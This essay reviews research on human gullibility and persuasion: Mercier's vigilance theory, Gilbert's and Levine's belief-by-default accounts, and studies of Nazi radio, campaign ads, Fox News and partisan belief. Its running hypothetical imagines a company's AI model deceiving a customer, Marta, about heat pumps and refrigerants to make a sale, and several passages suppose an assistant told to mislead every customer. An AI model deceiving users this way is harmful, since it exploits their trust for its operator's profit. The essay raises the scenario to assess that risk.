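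Disbelief can also be the more dangerous error. *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not* points out that ignoring a true warning can do far more harm than heeding a false one. If the assistant wrongly tells Marta that her old boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide, she might pay for an unnecessary inspection, but ignoring a true warning could kill her. It would therefore be sensible to lean towards believing warnings, which a dishonest persuader can exploit by phrasing a sales pitch as a warning.

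Mercier also explains why people might so often trust too little. If you refuse to lend a neighbour your drill, you keep it safe, but you can easily overlook the favours you will never get in return. Distrust can also keep people from learning whom to trust. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's book, describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were the best at telling whom to trust. Perhaps they had learned from being let down, though people who judge others well may trust more because they are let down less often.

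### Lasting deceptions and mistaken beliefs

William Buckner, who reviewed Mercier's book at Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are discerning but denies that this makes successful deception rare. He thinks the failures of modern propaganda are weak evidence that it is rare, because people did not evolve with mass media. He argues that in small societies, sorcerers and secret societies have long profited from knowing, or seeming to know, what others do not. For example, blacksmith clans among the Mande of West Africa encourage the belief that they have a dangerous spiritual power, which makes it hard for outsiders to take up the trade. Buckner also cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who argues that competition among shamans produces ever more elaborate performances. This suggests that vigilant audiences may make deceivers more skilled without reducing their number.

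Mercier could reply that people often hold such beliefs without acting on them much, and that the sick want somebody to do something whether or not a shaman is convincing. The blacksmiths may also not be deceiving anyone, since they generally believe in their own power, according to the anthropologist Patrick McNaughton. Still, a belief that keeps competitors out of a trade has practical consequences and benefits the people who encourage it. Buckner's examples show that a false belief can serve one group for generations among people who know its members personally, though they don't show how often deception succeeds.

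Buckner adds that people are credulous about claims that fit what they already think. This is a problem for plausibility checking, which can be no better than the beliefs it relies on. Mercier answers, in the 80,000 Hours interview, that someone who rejects a truth because of a mistaken belief has made the mistake alone, and communication has at worst failed to correct it. His example is bloodletting, which about a third of the world's cultures have practised. Many of them had never heard of Galen, though historians often blame the practice's popularity on the authority of ancient physicians like him. People seem to find it natural to get something out of a sick body.

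That reply works for truths people reject, but less well for falsehoods they accept. If Marta vaguely suspects that heat pumps struggle in winter, a boiler company can tell her that they stop working below freezing. The claim is false, but it passes her check easily and may determine what she buys. Many of her background beliefs also came from other people, so a falsehood she accepts this year can become a belief she uses to judge claims next year.

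## The record of mass persuasion

If people check claims and sources as Mercier describes, a message sent to millions of strangers should change few minds. Mercier thinks the history of propaganda and election campaigns confirms this. But a message can also fail for reasons that have little to do with checking. If the energy company posts Marta a leaflet about heat pumps, she may compare it with what she knows and disagree. She may also throw it away unopened, know everything in it from the last ten leaflets, or get one from a boiler company the next day. Her judgment explains the failure only if she weighs the leaflet and rejects it. In the other cases, the leaflet fails mostly because of her circumstances, which a new means of communication could change.

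### Nazi propaganda

Nazi propaganda is the usual example of mass persuasion that worked. The historian Ian Kershaw, on whose research Mercier draws, concluded that it worked mainly where it built on values and prejudices Germans already had. It helped make Hitler popular, but it could not make people disbelieve what they saw for themselves, such as military defeat late in the war.

Economists have since measured the effect of radio by comparing areas that could receive it with areas that could not. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) found that support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio during the last years of the Weimar Republic, when the government broadcast political news favourable to itself. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his party took over the broadcasts, and the effect reversed during the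 campaign for the March election, the last competitive one. In an earlier draft, the researchers estimated that one month of Nazi radio had fully undone the effect of the Weimar broadcasts.

Radio moved votes in whichever direction its controllers wanted, but its effect varied by place. Adena and colleagues found that once the Nazis were in power, radio helped the party recruit members and incited people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Antisemitic broadcasts had the most effect in places with a long history of antisemitism and a negative effect in places with little such history. Plausibility checking would produce this pattern, but it protected people only where they were already disposed to reject the propaganda.

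Schools probably did more lasting damage than radio. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used a national survey that asked Germans in 1996 and 2006 about their attitudes to Jews. One question, which they quote in *Taught to hate*, was whether Jews try to exploit their victim status for money. People born in the 1920s and 1930s still had much more negative views than other generations, and the difference was greatest among those born in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. Voigtländer and Voth think schooling was the likely cause, rather than radio or cinema.

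Parents and neighbours in those districts may also have passed on prejudice, but that would not easily explain why one generation stands out. For years, the children's teachers all taught them the same thing, and the children had few beliefs of their own to compare it with. Even so, Voth told Sokol (2015) that indoctrination "has to be compatible to something people already believe".

### Election campaigns

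Elections provide better evidence, because researchers can decide at random who receives a message. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns' letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements. They then ran nine more studies with Working America, a door-to-door canvassing organisation. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

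From the earlier experiments alone, the researchers' best guess was that contact in the last two months before a general election wins over one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they thought defensible was one in 175. When they added their own studies, the average effect of personal contact was 0.58 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.5 to 1.66.

The same canvassers were far more persuasive at other times. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, their visits raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In Ohio, visits that began in late August 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points. That effect had disappeared by election day, and visits nearer the election had no effect even at first.

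Between August and October, Ohio's voters heard much more about the candidates but presumably did not become more vigilant. Kalla and Broockman argue that by that stage of a campaign, the party label and competing messages leave a canvasser little to add. In a primary, the party label can't guide voters because all the candidates belong to the same party.

Researchers who show people advertisements in a survey know, as canvassers do, that people heard the message. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 presidential campaign advertisements on 34,000 people. Every week or two from March to November 2016, the researchers randomly assigned part of a national sample to watch campaign advertisements, while others watched one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved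 a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

Inattention cannot explain these results. The *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* reports that 91 to 96 per cent of those who had watched a campaign advertisement said afterwards that they had seen one. The small average effect also does not seem to come from large opposite effects cancelling out, since Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and attacks worked about as well as praise. It is still unclear whether everyone in each group moved slightly or a few people moved a lot.

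Campaigns also run such experiments themselves. In 2018 and 2020, Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns commissioned the company Swayable to test candidate advertisements. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) obtained the complete archive of these tests for *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The archive contained 146 experiments on 617 advertisements, with more than 500,000 people. Its completeness matters because campaigns and researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished.

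| Elections | Average effect of one advertisement on vote choice |
|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and other lower offices | 2.3 points |
| 2020, Congress and other lower offices | 1.2 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points |

Participants answered right after watching, so the table probably overstates the advertisements' effect on air. *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2020) adds that experiments often test a message away from the noise of a real campaign, or when voters' party loyalties are not fully active. In a field experiment by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), digital advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times had only a small effect on the vote where they ran.

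Small effects can still decide elections. Hewitt and colleagues use an earlier estimate that television advertising costs a campaign about $200 per vote gained. At that price, spending $5 million gains 25,000 votes. They also found that an advertisement is often 50 per cent more or less effective than the average, so choosing a better advertisement could gain another 12,500. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale University press release, Coppock also said that effects as small as those he found can decide elections. Persuasion can therefore determine who governs even when the public is very hard to persuade, which counts against the claim that ordinary judgment is protection enough.

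### Cases of greater influence

People spend far more time watching cable news than they spend watching an advertisement. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan studied 9,256 American towns, about a fifth of which gained access to the conservative channel Fox News between 1996 and 2000, largely for reasons unrelated to local politics. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox than in those without it. Since only some people in those towns watched the channel, the economists calculated that it had persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how one counts the audience.

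Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu, in *Bias in Cable News* (2017), used the fact that people watch a channel more when its channel number is low. Where a lower number led people to watch Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.3 points. They also estimated, using a model of how viewers choose channels and change their views over the years, that without Fox the Republican share of the 2008 presidential vote would have been about 6 points lower. That estimate depends much more on the model's assumptions than the 0.3-point figure does, but even a fraction of it would exceed any effect found in the experiments on advertisements.

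Many viewers of partisan television, such as Fox, are weak partisans or independents, and some disagree with the channel they watch, according to PsyPost's *Partisan TV consumption more widespread and isolated than previously thought*.

The effect of radio in Rwanda is more disputed. During the 1994 genocide, the station RTLM urged listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with better and worse reception in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) and attributed about 10 per cent of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. The political scientist Scott Straus had argued in 2007 that radio was not a primary cause. He examined the station's reach and the timing and content of its broadcasts, and interviewed perpetrators, most of whom described being recruited face to face.

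These conclusions are compatible, since 10 per cent of the violence in a genocide is an enormous number of crimes, even if most of the violence had other causes. It is also unclear how much the broadcasts worked by changing beliefs about Tutsis. Listeners could correctly infer that powerful people wanted the killing and would not punish it. Someone could act on that inference without believing anything false, so even perfect vigilance would not have prevented the crime.

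The most direct test of partisan television is an experiment with 763 regular Fox viewers, reported in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025). They watched about 14 hours of Fox a week (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*). In September 2020 the researchers paid a random 40 per cent of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. To make sure the paid viewers watched, the researchers quizzed them on the programmes, and they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly on average (Broockman and Kalla, interviewed by Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*).

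These viewers were overwhelmingly Donald Trump supporters with a low opinion of CNN, and the researchers thought they might reject its reporting. Instead, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they became 6 points more likely than the comparison group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that they also became 13 points less likely to agree that activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won.

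Participants' loyalties changed much less. Their rating of Trump fell by 3 points, and they did not change party. The researchers detected no effect on participants' votes, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a small one.

The viewers learned from a source they distrusted, which fits open vigilance better than the idea that partisans ignore whatever the other side says. They did not come to like CNN any better, but they lost some trust in Fox and became more likely to think it would not report it if Trump did something bad. That was a sensible conclusion from a month of stories they had not seen on Fox. Their vigilance had done little to help them see this before the experiment, because it is hard to notice what a channel leaves out. CNN leaves things out too. Kalla pointed out that Fox had covered the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states, about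 fifteen times as much as CNN did.

Two months after the payments ended, most participants had gone back to watching Fox. Lempinen reports that their opinions had also returned to what they had been, though Kalla told the alumni magazine that the later data were inconclusive.

### Judgment and circumstance

Kalla and Broockman's experiments found that campaigns had almost no effect, which may suggest that people are hard to persuade. Opposing campaigns cancelling each other out cannot explain this result. Suppose each side's canvassers win over 2 per cent of the people they visit. The result of the election would not change, so canvassing might look useless. But if researchers kept one side's canvassers away from randomly chosen voters, they would still find the 2 per cent, because the other side would not know whom they had left out. Kalla and Broockman point out that their experiments worked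 this way.

Competing campaigns can also make voters hard to persuade by telling them nearly everything before the canvasser arrives. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tested this explanation against the view that voters stay loyal to their party whatever they hear. They showed 291 messages to 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential campaign. People were persuaded more by messages about candidates they knew less about and by messages with more information, according to the abstract in Democracy Chronicles' *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*. Some abandoned their own party's candidate. Voters' prior knowledge may also explain why advertisements had less effect in the presidential race than in lower-level races.

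A well-informed voter who ignores an argument she has already read in ten leaflets is judging sensibly, but she can do so only because somebody sent her those leaflets. This kind of resistance depends partly on a supply of competing information, which the Nazis cut off on German radio in 1933. It would also do little against a persuader who brought facts that people had not heard, or chose a subject they knew little about.

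The participants who switched to CNN watched it for more than 20 hours, as long as about 2,500 thirty-second advertisements. Most campaign messages are brief because no campaign can spend that long with each voter, but conversational AI could talk to each person at length and answer objections.

People's choice of media is also more a circumstance than a form of vigilance. It protects them from one side's persuasion but exposes them more to the other's. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences do not want to watch the alternatives. An AI persuader that people consulted for other purposes would not have to draw them away from a favourite channel.

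Campaigns also fail because they do not know whom to approach or what to say. Working America used early experiments to find persuadable voters and then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, according to Kalla and Broockman (2017). Hewitt and colleagues tested many common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive, such as making viewers angry or citing facts, and found that hardly any held from one election to the next. They calculated that a typical Senate campaign should therefore spend 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on experiments. They assumed that each new advertisement costs $15,000 to make, which software could reduce.

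Judgment best explains the resistance that persisted even when circumstances favoured the persuader. Nazi broadcasters had no rivals on the air, yet they repelled listeners in places with little history of antisemitism. Fox viewers who watched CNN for a month accepted many of its facts, but most kept their party and their candidate. A new technology would probably meet the same resistance, but that resistance need not come from careful checking. People also favour an answer merely because they think it is their own, so a Republican who keeps supporting Trump may be weighing the evidence or may only be attached to an old opinion.

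## The case that people believe by default and rarely notice lies

Campaigns and broadcasters mostly try to change opinions that people already hold. It is less clear what protects people who have no opinion yet. Suppose the energy company's assistant tells Marta that the refrigerant in its heat pumps is harmless if it leaks. Two psychological theories predict that she will believe it. Gilbert argues that she accepts the statement in the course of understanding it, while the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that she assumes the assistant is honest because nothing has made her suspicious.

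### Understanding and accepting

Gilbert took his idea from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. René Descartes had held that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that understanding a statement includes accepting it, and that people can reject it only afterwards.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two accounts to libraries. Descartes' librarian puts a red label on every novel and a blue one on every factual book, so nobody has assessed a book without a label. Spinoza's librarian labels only the novels. This saves a lot of work if most books are factual, but a new novel looks like a factual book until the librarian reads it.

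Descartes thought people understand a claim before they accept or reject it, while Spinoza thought they believe it as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards. Both accounts predict the same beliefs once people finish assessing a claim, so telling the accounts apart requires interrupting people before they finish. Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language, and showed them sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", with nonsense words in place of real Hopi. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. Sometimes a tone sounded just after that, and the student had to press a button. On Descartes' account, the interruption should affect true and false sentences alike. On Spinoza's, it should mainly make people remember false sentences as true.

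| What students remembered later | Without interruption | With interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences as true | 55% | 58% |
| True sentences as false | 22% | 17% |
| False sentences as false | 55% | 35% |
| False sentences as true | 21% | 33% |

Spinoza's account predicts this pattern, but the data are limited. Each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, so the drop from 55 to 35 per cent amounts to about fourteen answers. Even after an interruption, students remembered only a third of the false sentences as true.

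In a second experiment, 20 women watched smiling men and learned which of them were really happy. Interruption again harmed memory only for the false smiles, even when the women knew beforehand that a smile was false. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people cannot switch to disbelieving by default, though 20 participants are too few to rule out that a warning helps. In a third experiment, which used no tone, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged whether statements about it were true. About ten seconds before judging some of the statements, they had to read them quickly without judging them. They correctly rejected 83 per cent of the false statements they had not seen before, but only 76 per cent of those they had just read.

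In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone then tested whether such errors affect decisions. Participants read crime reports in which the colour of the text showed which statements were false. In one report the false statements made the crime look worse, and in the other they excused it. Some participants were distracted by also having to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. Everyone then recommended a prison term, with a maximum of 20 years. The essay *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?* reports that distracted participants recommended an average of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 5.83 when they excused it. Undistracted participants recommended averages of 7.03 and 6.03 years.

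Gilbert and colleagues also suggest why minds might work this way. An animal that stopped to assess everything it saw would not live long, so it makes sense to believe one's eyes first and correct mistakes later. If the ability to understand speech developed from perception, people may treat "There's a charging rhinoceros!" much as they treat the sight of one. This comparison doesn't account for the possibility that the speaker is lying.

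### Why twyrins are a special case

Nobody knows anything about twyrins, so people can't check whether a claim about them is plausible. Learning that the claim is false also gives people little to remember. If a twyrin isn't a doctor, it could be anything else, whereas if "Marta's boiler works" is false, people can picture Marta in a cold house. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov tested this difference in *Believe It or Not* (2005). They found that interrupting people damaged their memory that a statement was false only when knowing it was false gave them no useful information.

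Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeated the Hopi procedure with statements about the real world. Their 36 students had firm beliefs about some of these, such as "Soft soap is edible", and hardly any about others, such as "Tooth paste contains sulfur". When students knew little, a distracting tone reduced correct answers about false statements from 55 to 45 per cent. When they knew a lot, the drop was only from 83 to 79 per cent, which could be due to chance. Knowledge therefore gives considerable protection, though this experiment can't show that it is complete.

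In a further experiment, participants judged only whether words were spelled correctly, but the words formed true or false sentences. False sentences interfered with answering "yes", even though their truth had no bearing on the task. So people seem to notice a clash with what they know even when they have no reason to look for one. This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that rejecting a claim always takes a separate effort, and it is close to the rough, low-effort check that Sperber and colleagues describe.

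Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, also repeated the Hopi study with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, participants mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse, but when the statements were implausible, they more often mistook true ones for false. If people first accepted everything, they would lean towards "true" in both cases.

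Someone who calls a false statement true in a memory test may also be guessing. In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) showed claims about invented brands to 208 people. Most claims had a badge marking them as true or false, and the researchers used a statistical model to separate memory from guesswork. In a group that saw mostly true claims, people who recognised a claim had a 62 per cent chance of remembering a "true" badge and a 66 per cent chance of remembering a "false" one. In a group that saw mostly false claims, the figures were 61 and 57 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, whereas Spinoza's account predicts clearly better memory for "false".

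When participants could not remember the badge, they tended to guess whichever kind had been more common. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, found that people's guesses also follow plausibility, while they remember a verdict better if it surprises them. One statement in the study, that you can marry a dead person in France, sounds implausible but is true. Much of what looked like automatic belief in Gilbert's experiments may have been reasonable guessing by people who expect most statements to be true.

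*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found that distracted people who read a correction of an unfamiliar claim believed the claim no more than people who had never seen it. If distracted people kept believing whatever they understood, the correction would have taught them the myth, and fact-checks would mislead busy readers. The correction didn't reduce distracted readers' belief either, though it did reduce belief among undistracted readers.

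### When people know that a statement is false

The crime-report experiment has held up better than the twyrin experiment, but the results don't fit either side's view. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, played recorded crime reports to 74 students in Brussels. They told the students beforehand that one of the two speakers would read only false statements, taken from unrelated cases. The students still judged a criminal more harshly when the false statements made the crime look worse. The difference was about half a standard deviation, and distraction did not increase it. In a written version with 43 students, which was closer to the 1993 original, the difference was at least a full standard deviation in both the distracted and undistracted groups.

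Students also remembered more false statements as true than true ones as false. They labelled statements they had never heard as false more often than true, so a general tendency to answer "true" doesn't explain this.

If distraction makes no difference, lack of effort can't be what stops people from rejecting falsehoods, which counts against Gilbert's explanation. But the result also counts against the view that people are vigilant, since these students knew which statements to ignore and had nothing else to do. The false statements were part of a coherent story, and the bias was weaker when Pantazi and colleagues presented statements as lists, perhaps because a detail is hard to discard once it has helped a story make sense. Students also had only the labels to rely on, since nothing they knew about the world made the false details unlikely.

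### Repetition

People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) reviews decades of experiments that found this effect with trivia and fake news headlines, after delays of minutes to weeks, and in people of high and low cognitive ability. Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition raised people's ratings even of statements that contradicted what they knew, such as the claim that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots. Plausibility checking thus depends on people both having the relevant knowledge and bringing it to mind.

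Most psychologists explain the effect by familiarity. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people treat the ease as a sign of truth. This makes some sense, because a familiar claim is usually one that somebody has made before, and most of what people say is true. On this explanation, repetition affects how people rate the repeated statement but gives them no new belief.

Gilbert's theory implies that people who read a statement come to believe it, which should affect their other beliefs. In three experiments with 1,020 people, Mikell and Powell tested whether reading one statement changed ratings of different statements that it implied or contradicted. One of the statements participants read first was that no American astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Someone who believed this should doubt the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia broke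 up over Texas in 2003. The researchers found such effects even though they had given participants no reason to believe the first statement. Familiarity can't easily explain why a sentence about Columbia would seem less true to participants who had not seen that sentence before.

This is the best recent evidence for something like belief by default. *Belief*, the philosophical paper mentioned earlier, likewise argues that people use information they took in while distracted as a premise in later reasoning. These beliefs may be weak, however, because average ratings could change even if participants would have given up the false statement as soon as someone asked them to bet on it.

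### Levine's truth-default

Levine's theory is more about whether people think a speaker is honest than whether they think a sentence is true. The truth-default is the tendency to assume messages are honest unless something triggers suspicion. Levine thinks the possibility of a lie usually doesn't occur to people in ordinary conversation. He lists several things that can make them suspicious: an apparent motive to deceive, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself, a conflict with known facts, or a warning from someone else. A weak trigger may not make them suspicious, and people who look into a suspicion and find nothing go back to assuming honesty.

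He considers the default sensible because most people are honest most of the time. In a 2010 survey by Kim Serota, Levine and Franklin Boster, 1,000 American adults reported how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty per cent reported none, and 5 per cent of respondents accounted for nearly half of all the lies. Some respondents may have lied in their answers. But if the results are roughly right, Marta gains little from scrutinising each remark her friends make, and much more from learning which of her acquaintances lie often.

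When people do try to spot lies, they are bad at it. The 54 per cent accuracy on which Michaelian relied comes from a 2006 analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, who combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. On average, people correctly judged 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies. Since they also mistook 39 per cent of truths for lies, they could hardly tell the two apart.

In most of those experiments, half the messages were lies. Hee Sun Park and Levine pointed out in 2001 that accuracy depends on this proportion:

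accuracy = 61% × share of truths + 47% × share of lies

When half the messages are lies, this gives an accuracy of 54 per cent. If only a tenth are lies, accuracy rises to about 60 per cent, although people are no better at spotting them. The table compares this typical judge with someone who believes everything.

| Share of lies | Accuracy of the typical judge | Accuracy of someone who believes everything | Share of the judge's accusations that are correct |
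|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 12% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 48% | 10% | 92% |

When lies are rare, people are right far more often if they believe every message than if they try to pick out the lies. When they do try, nearly nine in ten of their accusations are against honest people. The truth-default avoids these mistakes by keeping people from judging most messages.

Accuracy scores count all mistakes equally, but believing a lie often does more harm than doubting a truth. In the earlier honey example, the forager gained 2 by acting on a true report and lost 6 by acting on a false one. If a tenth of reports are lies, she gains an average of 1.2 by believing them all and about 0.8 by judging each one as well as people do in the laboratory. She does best by judging each report only if between about 22 and 28 per cent are lies. If fewer are, she should believe them all, and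 if more are, she should ignore them all. A listener this poor at spotting lies does better by choosing whom to listen to than by studying each report.

### How lies come to light

Defenders of vigilance reply that these experiments leave out nearly everything people use to catch liars. A participant typically watches a short recording of a stranger who lied because the experimenter asked them to. The liar risks little by being caught, and believing the lie does the viewer no harm. The viewer cannot ask questions, look anything up, or talk to someone who knows the speaker.

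Levine largely agrees. In 2002 Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered. Most had found out later, often after days or weeks, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Hardly any had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw also found in 2010 that people distinguished truths from lies considerably better when they knew enough about the situation to compare it with what the speaker said.

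None of this shows that most lies are discovered, because the students could recall only the ones they had discovered. Evidence may also come too late to help the person who was deceived. If Marta learns after two winters that the assistant misled her about running costs, she can warn her neighbours, but the boiler is already gone.

### How far both views can be true

The strong form of Gilbert's claim, that nobody can understand a statement without first accepting it, is probably wrong. It fits badly with evidence that people quickly notice when a sentence conflicts with what they know, and that they lean towards answering "false" when a statement is implausible. It also contradicts the assumption of Sperber and colleagues that listeners can understand a message without accepting it. The weaker claim, that people tend to keep information they have no reason to reject, has much better support.

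Levine's theory is easier to combine with vigilance. Sperber and colleagues also think that people normally trust one another, and most of Levine's triggers are things that Mercier expects people to check, such as plausibility and motive. But in Sperber and colleagues' comparison with pedestrians, everybody is always paying some attention, whereas Levine thinks people mostly don't consider whether a speaker is lying until something prompts them to.

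Each seems right about a different check. The spelling experiment suggests that people compare what they read with what they know all the time and without trying. No similar evidence suggests that they constantly monitor a speaker's honesty. The adults who sensibly discounted advice from someone on commission did so after researchers told them the exact commission. So people probably notice implausible statements routinely but consider a speaker's motives mainly when something draws attention to them.

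A source can then mislead people most easily by saying plausible things about an unfamiliar subject while showing no sign of a motive. The assistant's claim about refrigerants is plausible and the subject is unfamiliar, and nothing in the assistant's manner suggests a motive. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that an AI's fluent, confident prose seems trustworthy whether or not it is. Only two of Levine's triggers remain. One is the company's interest in a sale, which Marta knows about but may not think of, and the other is a warning from somebody else.

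Believing by default is also sensible only while lies are rare. Even a prolific human liar can talk to only so many people in a day, which helps keep the overall share of lies low. A company could instruct its assistant to mislead customers in every conversation about refrigerants. If half of what the assistant told Marta about refrigerants were false, she would be wrong half the time if she believed it all, and only a little less often if she tried to pick out the lies and did as well as people do in laboratory studies.

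## The case that false beliefs are wanted rather than planted

Gilbert's and Levine's theories explain how people come to believe things they have no wish to believe. Marta does not care whether a refrigerant is harmless, but she dreads having builders in her kitchen. If a neighbour remarks that heat pumps never work in old houses, she may accept this at once and repeat it for months because it gives her a reason to keep her boiler. On the demand-side account, people accept many falsehoods because the falsehoods justify what they already want, show whose side they are on or entertain them. That would be a further reason not to measure gullibility by counting false beliefs.

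### Beliefs without consequences

Mercier's version of the account relies on Sperber's distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs, from *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997). Intuitive beliefs come from perception, simple inference or everyday testimony, and people act on them without deliberating. If Marta's sister texts that she is at home, Marta drives over. Reflective beliefs depend on another belief, such as that a priest or a physicist has vouched for them, and people can hold them confidently without quite understanding them. During Sperber's fieldwork in Ethiopia, for example, the Dorze told him that leopards were Christians who kept the fasts of the Orthodox Church, but they guarded their livestock as carefully on fast days as on any other day.

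Reflective beliefs can be true. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he firmly believes the Earth is spinning and circling the Sun, yet he never feels carsick. He also compared conspiracy theorists with people who have stumbled on a real conspiracy. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents usually keeps quiet or contacts a journalist anonymously, whereas people who believe that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 say so publicly and show no fear that such a ruthless agency will come after them.

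False beliefs can benefit the people who hold them. A flat-earther believes they know something that every scientist has missed, and they have friends who agree. In a small, distrustful group, saying something outrageous can prove loyalty, because outsiders will shun the speaker and leave them with nowhere else to go. Mercier credits this idea, "burning bridges", to the anthropologist Pascal Boyer and admits that it is hypothetical.

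Mercier's interviewer suggested that a critic might see a bait-and-switch, since people do profess absurd beliefs and Mercier then says these don't count. Mercier partly agreed, because he thinks people check a claim less carefully when being wrong about it wouldn't harm them. The harm to others can still be large, as it can be with the votes of undecided voters. People also sometimes act on such beliefs. In 2016, a man who believed that children were being held captive in a Washington pizzeria went there with a rifle, though most people who professed the same belief took no such action.

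The distinction also risks becoming circular. If researchers call a belief reflective because nobody acts on it, then reflective beliefs are harmless only by definition. Sperber's criterion avoids this problem, but it classes most of what people know about medicine as reflective, and people act on that knowledge when they take pills.

### The market for reasons

People can come to believe what suits them only if they find reasons that seem to support it. Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, calls this limit the rationalization constraint. No one could simply decide to believe that the moon is cheese, however much they were paid, and people flatter themselves less about traits that are easy to measure. Williams guesses that the constraint exists because people have to be able to defend their beliefs to others.

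Someone who wants to believe something that no one else wants to believe has to find their own reasons for it, but when millions want the same belief, other people can make a living by supplying the reasons. These suppliers compete for subscriptions, advertising money and admiration. They must also appear impartial, because customers who knew they were getting excuses could not use them to justify the belief.

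For the same reason, the best products are often accurate. Williams cites Riccardo Puglisi and James Snyder, who found that newspapers with Democratic readers covered Republican scandals more, while newspapers with Republican readers did the opposite. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that a newspaper's slant followed its readers' politics. Once they allowed for readers and region, two papers with the same owner were no more alike in slant than two chosen at random.

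The legal scholar Dan Kahan explains why ordinary people might want partisan reasons. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but expressing an opinion their group rejects can lose them friends. Siding with the group is therefore sensible for each member, even if the group ends up badly misinformed.

The supply of information still matters. The Fox viewers whom researchers paid to watch CNN learned from it, which would be odd if they watched television only to support fixed opinions. But they later returned to Fox, as the demand-side account would predict.

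### Testing for demand

If people give false answers to cheer for their side, they should answer more accurately when paid for correct answers. John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by asking Americans factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. A small payment for each correct answer narrowed the gap between the parties by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap narrowed by about 80 per cent. Many participants had evidently known the right answer or been aware that they didn't know it.

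In experiments by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021), payment had a smaller effect, narrowing the gaps only modestly. Participants who could look up the answers still went to sources that favoured their party. Peterson and Iyengar concluded that most partisans sincerely believed their wrong answers. Paying people can show whether they believe their answers but not why they believe them. Both results are compatible with the demand-side account, since people may profess a convenient falsehood or come to believe it.

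A second kind of evidence concerns who consumes falsehoods. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) followed 16,442 American voters on Twitter during the 2016 election and found that 1 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of the exposure to fake news sites. Differences in access explain little of this concentration, since everyone on Twitter could have followed the same accounts. However, the figures leave out politicians' falsehoods and accurate but misleading stories, which reach far more people.

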